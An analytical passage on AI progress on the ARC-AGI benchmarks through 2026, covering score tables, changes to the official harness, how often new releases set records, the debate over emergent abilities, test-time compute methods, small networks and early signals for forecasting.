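| 4 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The launch scores are from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the scores for the next two models are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores are from Faisal's report on the Foundation's annual results.

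The table omits Fable 5 because its score is only approximate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models reached around 20%, according to ARC Prize, but gives 7.8% as the record that Opus 5 broke. Fable 5 was already out when GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, though ARC Prize hadn't tested it yet, so GPT-5.6 Sol may never have been the best model available.

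OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the human tests that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, at 62.7%, but on a different set of games. ARC Prize found that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### The official test changed along the way

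The ARC-AGI-3 test changed during the period these scores cover. ARC Prize loosened the scoring in April, and a change on 1 June probably mattered more.

The earlier instructions only implied that a model could keep notes from one move to the next. Most models wrote out their thoughts anyway, but ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the name of a move, so they had no notes to carry forward. The new instructions state that what the model writes will stay available. ARC Prize didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

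GPT-5.5's 0.43% may therefore be too low, and some of the rise to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the new instructions, though nobody has measured how much. The Claude models are a better guide because the problem affected them less. Their scores also rose steeply after June, so the new instructions can't be the main explanation.

The other major change came in September, when ARC Prize added the Provider Adapter harness. It reported the new scores separately and continued the Standard series. The Standard harness seems to be essentially the old one renamed. In July, OpenAI described an official harness that discarded a model's hidden reasoning after every move but kept its visible notes, which matches ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness.

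The 99.9% has no earlier score to compare it with. The nearest is from OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, which used similar settings but ran on the 25 public games. The model scored 38.3%, against 13.3% on the same games with the official harness. Comparing the official 7.8% from July with the 99.9% from September therefore counts a change of software as progress in the model. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score still rose sharply over those two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

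### The prize competition caught up

The Kaggle competition is a check on whether only the largest companies' models improved. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and that the best system scored 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a task. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% around the same time.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, competing under the name Fields Model. Three other teams also passed 85%. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the grand prize would have gone to the top score even if it was below 85%, because this was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That would have been far ahead of the previous year's winner, if the two sets of tasks are about equally hard.

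Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that version is still unclaimed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter harness. The 100% is the fairer comparison with Tufa Labs' score because contestants write their own harnesses.

In both contests, small systems on tight budgets were no more than months behind frontier models, and on ARC-AGI-2 they were roughly level. The two groups were tested on different hidden tasks, so the difference between the small systems' 91.25% and Opus 5's 90.4% is not meaningful.

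### How often a new flagship substantially advanced the record

ARC-AGI-3 is the best version for counting substantial gains, because its list of results is fairly complete and all of them come from the same harness. The next table compares each release after the benchmark's launch with the best earlier score from any developer. A gain counts as substantial if it is at least 10 percentage points or one unit of log-odds.

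| Release | Record before | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Substantial by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.37% | 0.18% | none | none | neither |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.1 | 0.2 | neither |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.43% | 1.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | log-odds only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 | log-odds only |
| Opus 5 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 | both |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.2% | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 | both |
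| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.7% | 49.8% | none | none | neither |
| Fable 5.2 | 62.7% | 81.2% | 18.5 | 0.9 | points only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 81.2% | 70.3% | none | none | neither |

Three of the nine releases gained at least 10 points, and four gained at least one unit of log-odds. Only Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did both. If Fable 5 is included at 20%, four of the ten releases gained at least 10 points.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says that OpenAI compared its new model with Fable 5.2 when the new model launched. Fable 5.2 must therefore have been out already, which is the basis for the order of the last two rows. Reversing them wouldn't change either verdict.

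The older versions give a similar share, on weaker evidence. The account of ARC-AGI-2 above covers nine flagships from Grok 4 to Opus 5 (counting GPT-5.4 by its Pro version). At most three of them beat the previous record by 10 points: Grok 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This count is an upper bound because developers released other models in between, which may account for some of the gains. On ARC-AGI-1, o1 and the o3 preview made large gains, while GPT-4o, Grok 4 and GPT-5 did not. Across all versions, at most 8 of 23 cases were large gains, or about a third.

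The chance of a large gain depends heavily on the current record, so applying that third to every new model would be a mistake. On ARC-AGI-3, four releases came when the record was below 5%, and none gained 10 points. Of the four that came when the record was between 5% and 80%, three gained that much.

The forecast also depends on how the question is worded. The answer to "Will the next release do much better?" was no for most releases, even during the fastest period. The answer to "Will any model do much better within three months?" is more likely to be yes, since several companies each release a flagship model every few months. The ARC-AGI-3 record rose from 1.5% on 1 June 2026 to 62.7% about three months later.

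Version numbers are a poor guide to which release will raise ARC-AGI scores the most. GPT-5 set no record on either version of ARC-AGI available at the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 times as high as GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3.

Nine releases is also a very small sample. Even if the releases were independent, three out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 65%. They aren't independent, because companies adopt similar methods at similar times and each new record raises the score the next model has to beat.

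### Time from launch to 85%

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. How long models took to reach 85% depends on which results count.

| Version | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 5 years: o3 preview, December 2024, over the cost limit | Between 6 and 7 years at most: Opus 4.8, by June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 13 months: GPT-5.5, April 2026, self-reported | 16 months at most: Opus 5, July 2026 |
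| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Just over 5 months: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Provider Adapter harness | Not reached after 8 months: Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, Standard harness |

On either reading, ARC-AGI-1 took far longer than its successors, but much of the difference comes from the choice of start date. In 2019 no language model could seriously attempt the tasks, and few companies cared about the benchmark before the million-dollar prize of June 2024. Counting from the prize, ARC-AGI-1 took six months on the lenient reading. The times for the three versions are then 6, 13 and 5 months, which show no trend.

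The cases also overlap. On the lenient reading, models reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 less than five months apart. Opus 5 both scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3. A single burst of progress in 2026 could account for both cases. It is probably more accurate to treat the three cases as two observations, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and the improvement of mid-2026.

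Scores on a new version of ARC-AGI can rise from near zero to 85% in about a year or less, but three intervals are too few to extrapolate from. Extending the lenient series of roughly 60, 13 and 5 months would give the next version only one or two months. That forecast would rest on two ratios, and the larger one, between 60 and 13 months, disappears if the first interval is measured from 2024.

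## Why steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

The ARC-AGI-3 record rose by about 60 points in the summer of 2026, but the models may have improved more gradually. Depending on how a benchmark converts ability into a score, scores can stay nearly flat for a long time while models steadily improve, then rise sharply. Several features of ARC-AGI-3 have this effect.

### Reliability compounds over many steps

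Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰. Steady improvement in p can therefore look like a sudden jump in the share of tasks finished, and the jump looks sharper when tasks are longer.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
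|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task a model can finish with a given success rate s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. At 99% reliability per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 690. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

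The formula assumes that reliability stays constant during a task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one in this test had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps. A change in how models work can therefore raise scores even faster than the formula suggests.

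In ARC-AGI-3, compounding comes from the levels, because a player has to finish each one to reach the next, and later levels count for more. Take a six-level game and a model that passes each level with probability q and never wastes a move. Its expected score is

(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵ + 6q⁶) / 21

The table uses this formula to work back from actual scores with the Standard harness to the value of q that would produce them.

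| Model | Score | Implied chance of passing each level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 30.2% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 90% |
| Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 95% |

The score rose by 7 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the implied chance rose by 40. The score then rose by 55 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and the implied chance rose by 42. Under this simple model, OpenAI made about the same progress both times, but only the second step looked like a breakthrough.

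Real levels aren't equally hard and models do waste moves, so the percentages are only illustrative. Going from 8% to 90% in under five months is still very fast on any scale.

### The squared penalty for extra moves

The action efficiency score uses a square, which can also make steady improvement look sudden. On a level where a person needs 10 moves, a model that goes from 100 moves to 20 raises its score only from 1% to 25%. Cutting eight more moves raises it to 69%, and cutting another two raises it to 100%.

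In official runs, the 100-move case would score zero because it exceeds ARC Prize's move limit. Reaching the limit also ends the game, so a model that is too slow on level 2 never gets to try levels 3 to 6.

This penalty probably explains less of the 2026 rise than you would expect from the arithmetic. Scores rose mainly because models came to understand more of the games. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It calls this a "binary-like pattern", and had expected models to go through a stage of solving games with far more moves than people need. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, and was at or above the human level on four of them.

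### Tasks of similar difficulty fall together

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length treatment of deep learning theory, explains how a smooth change in a model's ability can produce a sharp change in its test score. Ability is continuous, but the test has a threshold, and the score records only whether the model is above it.

The closer the tasks are in difficulty, the more suddenly the score rises. Suppose that models' ability starts at 0 and rises by 10 units a year, and that a model passes every task whose difficulty is below its ability. If the tasks' difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the score climbs 10 points a year and takes eight and a half years to reach 85%. If they are spread evenly from 50 to 60, the score stays at zero for five years and then reaches 85% in about ten months.

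ARC Prize's selection rules exclude the easiest levels and the hardest games, which narrows the range of difficulty, but the remaining games still vary a lot in how hard they are for people.

The spread may be narrower for models, because one missing ability can block many games at once. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest this. With the Provider Adapter harness, which let it keep its reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, so it could solve almost all the games it had failed with the Standard harness.

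### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps well before ARC-AGI-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of its examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion.

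Experts can also misread a flat score. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. Google's much larger PaLM later did better than chance without the redesign they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played a part. On six tasks, they found that models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

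Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring explains most of the apparent jump. Their main argument applies the compounding calculation above to the symbols in an answer. If a model has to get five digits right, its accuracy is roughly the fifth power of its accuracy on one digit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a smooth curve. Using much larger test sets, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were sometimes right.

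On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language model tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had reported appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, which give no partial credit. For LaMDA, the jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all stayed flat until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain point, and then all three improved. This is fairly strong evidence that scoring alone doesn't explain the jumps, since switching to the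 Brier score had made other jumps disappear.

Whether a model learns a skill can also depend on chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. The copies split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that hadn't, even on a continuous measure of error, while the probability of learning it changed smoothly with scale. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found something similar with ten copies at each model size. On a simple repetition task, some copies of small models never learned the skill, while all the copies at the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training. If this holds for frontier models, a forecaster can at best give a probability that the next model will have a particular skill.

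A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a study by Sun and Wang that covered thousands of openly available models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling so many different models could hide jumps within a single model family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

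The dispute applies only loosely to ARC-AGI, because most of these studies compare versions of one model that differ in size or amount of training, whereas the ARC-AGI record compares different companies' products. A smooth metric is also hard to find for ARC tasks. The share of correct cells can be misleading, because in the bar puzzle described earlier, a model that copies the test grid unchanged gets every cell right except those in one bar.

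### Measuring progress before the score moves

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an attempt to use much smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate and averaged over problems. On this measure, going from a 0.1% pass rate to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, although the first change barely affects an ordinary score.

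OpenAI found that this average followed a simple curve:

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

C is the computation used in training, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the group of problems that OpenAI shows in detail and nearly as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

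The method can't estimate a pass rate for problems that small models never solve, which are the ones an ARC forecaster most needs to predict. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. If a model's true pass rate is one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At the price of ARC Prize's cheapest GPT-6 Astra run, 3,000 attempts at one ARC-AGI-3 game would cost nearly $1 million.

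### Signs that a near-zero score is about to rise

The number of levels completed is the easiest early signal to track, because it rises well before the score does. A model that finishes the first three levels of every six-level game at human speed has completed half the levels but scores only 29%. Finishing only the tutorial levels earns less than 5%.

A model can win a tutorial level without understanding the game. In one public game, Opus 4.7 won level 1 in 37 moves using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. It applied the same theory on level 2 and never recovered. ARC Prize concluded from cases like this that progress on early levels is a noisy sign of understanding.

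Finishing a whole game was a better sign. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol became the first frontier model verified to do so, and about two weeks later Opus 5 finished five more public games. According to ARC Prize's analysis, which Alberto quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics and failed later, in planning. Where a model fails can therefore be more informative than its score, but someone has to read the replays to identify it.

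Success under easier conditions can also reveal hidden ability. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize reasonably took this as evidence that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the first result also showed that a model with a near-zero official score could read the screen and carry out a winning strategy. Similarly, OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game once it could keep its earlier reasoning. No model on the leaderboard had got past level 1 of that game.

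Falling move counts would have given little warning of the jump, because models mostly skipped the stage of winning in many moves. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, didn't reliably predict scores on ARC-AGI-3 either. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, at 92.5% against 90.4%, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

A warning sign is useful only if it rarely appears when no rise follows. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticizes earlier work on predicting jumps during training for rarely checking this. Its own tests included 18 training runs in which the skill could not develop, and its method gave no false alarms on them. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.

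A developer's first ARC score above 1% may signal a coming jump, and past scores allow a rough check. OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with its next flagship, Anthropic's from 1.5% to about 20% and then 30.2%, and xAI's from 2.1% to 10.1%, each within about two months. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 3.3%, and an updated version reached only 5.8%. In six cases where a developer's model scored below 1%, the developer's next listed release stayed below 10%. The xAI and DeepSeek comparisons are less certain because ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness produced each score. All of these cases come from a few months of unusually fast progress, so a first score above 1% might be a much weaker signal in a slower year.

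## Reasoning at test time as a cause of the large gains

Language models grew much larger between 2020 and early 2024, but ARC-AGI-1 scores rose little. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 contest. The best contest score by any kind of system on the private tasks rose only from 20% to 33% in about four years. Among models that answered directly, Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5% in 2024, about the same as GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%, so ordinary models were improving, but slowly.

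Chollet's explanation, which he gave to Patel, is that a model retrieves stored procedures, but an ARC task needs a new combination of them. A model that answers immediately also has no chance to check its rule against every example. The systems that did much better used more test-time compute, which is computation used while answering a problem rather than during training.

### Writing thousands of programs

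In June 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% with GPT-4o, which scored 5% when it answered directly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes his method. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs for each task, each one a guess at the rule. Ordinary software ran every program on the example inputs and checked the results against the example outputs. Greenblatt also had GPT-4o debug the most promising programs that failed. Programs that got the examples right then produced the answer for the test input.

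In the earlier bar puzzle, a program that turns the lowest bar yellow gets the first two examples right and the third wrong, so the software discards it. Because the software filters the programs this way, GPT-4o only needs to generate a correct program once in a few thousand tries and doesn't have to identify it.

Greenblatt found that accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of programs, k:

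score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(k)

Each tenfold increase in k therefore adds the same number of points, b. ARC Prize estimated that reaching 85% would take about 100 million programs per task, which implies that b is about 9 points. Chollet and colleagues estimated that this would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. GPT-4o's guesses were not clearly better than a blind search. Chollet and colleagues point out that the 2020 contest entries, which used brute-force search and no LLM, could together solve 49% of the private tasks.

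### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the model's weights for each task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) first turn the task's examples into practice puzzles. If a task has three example pairs, they hide one pair's output and have the model predict it from the other two pairs, then repeat this for the other pairs. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids gives up to 250 practice puzzles per task.

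The model trains briefly on these, changing only a small set of added weights. It then solves several rotated or flipped versions of the real test puzzle. Software restores the answers to the original orientation and submits the two most common. The next task starts from the original model.

On 80 public tasks, test-time training made a one-billion-parameter model about six times as accurate. Without the transformed copies, the model solved 55% fewer tasks. A model three times the size was more accurate before test-time training, but not after it. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the full public set with this method, and about 62% when Akyürek and colleagues combined it with systems that write programs.

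Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman began using test-time training on ARC in 2023. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), they report that voting over transformed versions of each task raised their score on the private tasks by a factor of 2.6, and that test-time training raised it by a further factor of 3. Their team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% in the 2024 contest.

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) compares the effects of training before and during the test on two small networks, VARC and TRM. Increasing test-time training about 20-fold raised the score in every comparison, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. Roughly tripling pretraining always helped TRM but helped VARC in only four of eight comparisons. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences are unreliable, but the effect of test-time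 training is consistent.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1 does the extra work itself by writing out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train it to do this well. OpenAI has disclosed few details, but ARC Prize thinks the rewards probably came from automatic checks in mathematics and code, and from human ratings elsewhere. A model trained this way can break a problem into steps and try another rule when one doesn't fit.

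At first this hardly helped on ARC. The o1 preview scored 18% in September 2024, four points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took about ten times as long per task. ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and that it would still struggle with problems that need new reasoning. Three months later, the o3 preview scored 75.7%, and Chollet called it a breakthrough.

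Chollet speculates that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while a second model rates how promising they are. If he is right, o3 resembles Greenblatt's system, but with plain English instead of Python. English instructions can express more kinds of rule, but a computer can't run them to check whether they work, so a model has to evaluate them and may be wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training on public ARC tasks helped the preview.

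### Refinement loops

A refinement loop proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to propose a better one, whereas program sampling mostly makes separate guesses. Jeremy Berman's loop, for example, has a model write instructions for a task in plain English, tests them and revises the best ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2025, when the best models alone scored about 16%.

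Poetiq's loop, which held the record that December, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. It also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31, according to ARC Prize. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the same approach later reached 75% with GPT-5.2 in Poetiq's own tests.

New models soon matched such gains without the added software. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. That was close to Poetiq's 54% from the same month.

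In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training and long chains of thought as refinement loops, because both improve a solution step by step. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. This definition covers nearly every successful system, so attributing the gains to refinement doesn't explain why one system does better than another.

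### What extra computation buys

According to ARC Prize, the o3 preview's high-compute setting used 172 times as much compute as its low-compute setting. It failed about half as many tasks. The table compares this result with the other methods, assuming that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

| System | Increase | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
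| Greenblatt's program sampling, ARC-AGI-1 (projected) | 49,000 times the programs | 43% to 85% | 9 |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 172 times the compute | 75.7% to 87.5% | 5 |
| VARC, ARC-AGI-1 | 20 times the test-time training | 6.1 points (median) | 5 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI-1 | 20 times the test-time training | 5.4 points (median) | 4 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 38 times the cost | 31% to 54% | 15 |

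The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the systems start from different scores and the table measures the increases in different units. But they suggest that giving a fixed system more compute raises its score fairly little. At o3's rate, going from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7% would take more than ten successive tenfold increases in compute. Most of that jump must have come from how OpenAI trained the model and how the model used its compute.

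Scores that first required an expensive setting soon became much cheaper. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64 a task. The o3 preview had scored 87.5% a year earlier at about 390 times that cost. DeepSeek's two-cent result followed in July 2026. OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost using a later model's price of $80 per million tokens.

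ARC-AGI-2 followed the same pattern. Poetiq scored 54% at $31 a task in December 2025, and by August 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at four cents a task, according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026). A very expensive score can therefore be an early sign of what ordinary models will score about a year later.

On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning can make a run cheaper. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. This is probably because a model that figures out a game finishes it in fewer moves, and every move costs money. Scores don't always rise with effort, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and only 17.5% at low effort.

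### From wrong theories to working models

In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3 to find out why both scored below 1%, and found three recurring errors. AI coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and staff checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the official runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs that prompted it to describe what it was doing.

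In the most common failure, a model observed something correctly but never turned it into a rule. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a pattern shown in the corner by turning a bucket the right way and then dipping it. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had found that one key turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. The third error was winning a level without learning the game. For example, Opus 4.7 beat a tutorial with its false theory about teleporting.

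The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory early and kept to it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, for example, it described the mirror effect that the game depends on, but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Pong and other games.

Four months later, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra was using its notes to write compact symbolic models of the games. It recorded the objects, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it had made up. One plan in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms. Another note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces.

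ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. A check like this would have shown that Opus 4.7's teleporting theory was wrong as soon as a click failed to move the character.

In the run where Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, it used about half as many moves as the baseline on average.

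The difference in cost is too small to explain the difference in scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% at a cost of around $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Astra scored 62.7%, about 146 times as high, at 2.6 times the cost. Astra's symbolic notes are a plausible reason, because they turn observations into rules that it can reuse on the next level. But ARC Prize picked the examples of these notes from a few games, so they show that Astra can derive such rules, not how much its score depends on them.

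### How small a network can be

Several tiny networks have scored surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that the puzzles don't require a huge model. In 2025, Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. It has a slow planning part and a fast working part, and it revises its answers by feeding them back into itself. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms a score of 32% on the semi-private tasks and tests which parts of the design matter.

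HRM's two-part structure made little difference, since an ordinary network of the same size came within about five points. Revision mattered far more, with a single round adding 13 points. HRM also learned mostly from the examples in the test puzzles. It scored 41% on the public tasks with its full training data, and 31% when ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from that data. HRM is therefore mainly another case of test-time training.

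The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified this design to seven million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes this score to repeated passes through the network, which make up for its small size. However, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM got most of its accuracy from the first pass, and that voting over 1,000 samples added almost 11 points. Both papers may be right, because the HRM tests showed that training with revision helped HRM even when it made only one pass at test time.

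Later networks scored higher. A simplified version of TRM, described in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), scored 50.0%. In September 2026, Cognizant reported about 76% for a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch in about four hours on one graphics processor (*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). The o3 preview had scored 82.8% on the same public tasks at its cheaper setting.

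*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that these small networks can still be expensive to run, because they make many passes over many versions of each puzzle. HRM's verified run, including its training, cost $1.48 a task, nearly three times as much as GPT-5, and scored about half as high.

The small networks are also narrow. TRM scored zero when testers replaced the label identifying each puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM and its simplified version scored only about 8%, and Cognizant's network scored 17%. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on that version in the 2026 contest, running offline on a small budget, but this was months after frontier models had passed 85%.

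General ability seems to matter more on ARC-AGI-3, which gives no solved examples to train on. Tufa Labs won a mid-contest prize there in June 2026 with an open 27-billion-parameter model that plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and to using images, and found that hand-built tools made the system worse.

### New methods or steady scaling?

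Chollet took o3 as proof that progress depends on new ideas. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. If each jump in ARC scores came from a new training method, forecasting scores means forecasting inventions, which is very hard. But if the jumps came from scaling up existing reasoning training, they should be somewhat predictable from trends in that training.

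For 2024, both readings are partly right. Years of building larger models had raised scores little, so the new method was necessary. But the first model to use it, the o1 preview, scored only four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The large gain came three months later from a second model of the same general kind. Even ARC Prize, which had tested the method, didn't expect such a large gain so soon.

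Steady scaling is the more likely explanation for the 2026 gains. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", but its account doesn't identify a new training method. The simple model of game levels in the previous section also implies that OpenAI made about equal progress in each of its last two steps, although the second raised scores far more. This is only moderate evidence, because companies keep their training methods secret and could have used a new one without announcing it.

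Forecasters may also be able to anticipate a method, because outsiders sometimes build it as software around a model before it appears in a model itself. Greenblatt's program search came six months before o3. In July 2026, about seven weeks before ARC Prize published Astra's results, an agent that builds and checks a Python model of each game scored 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, according to its developer. These cases are easy to pick out in hindsight, and there is no evidence that OpenAI copied either system.

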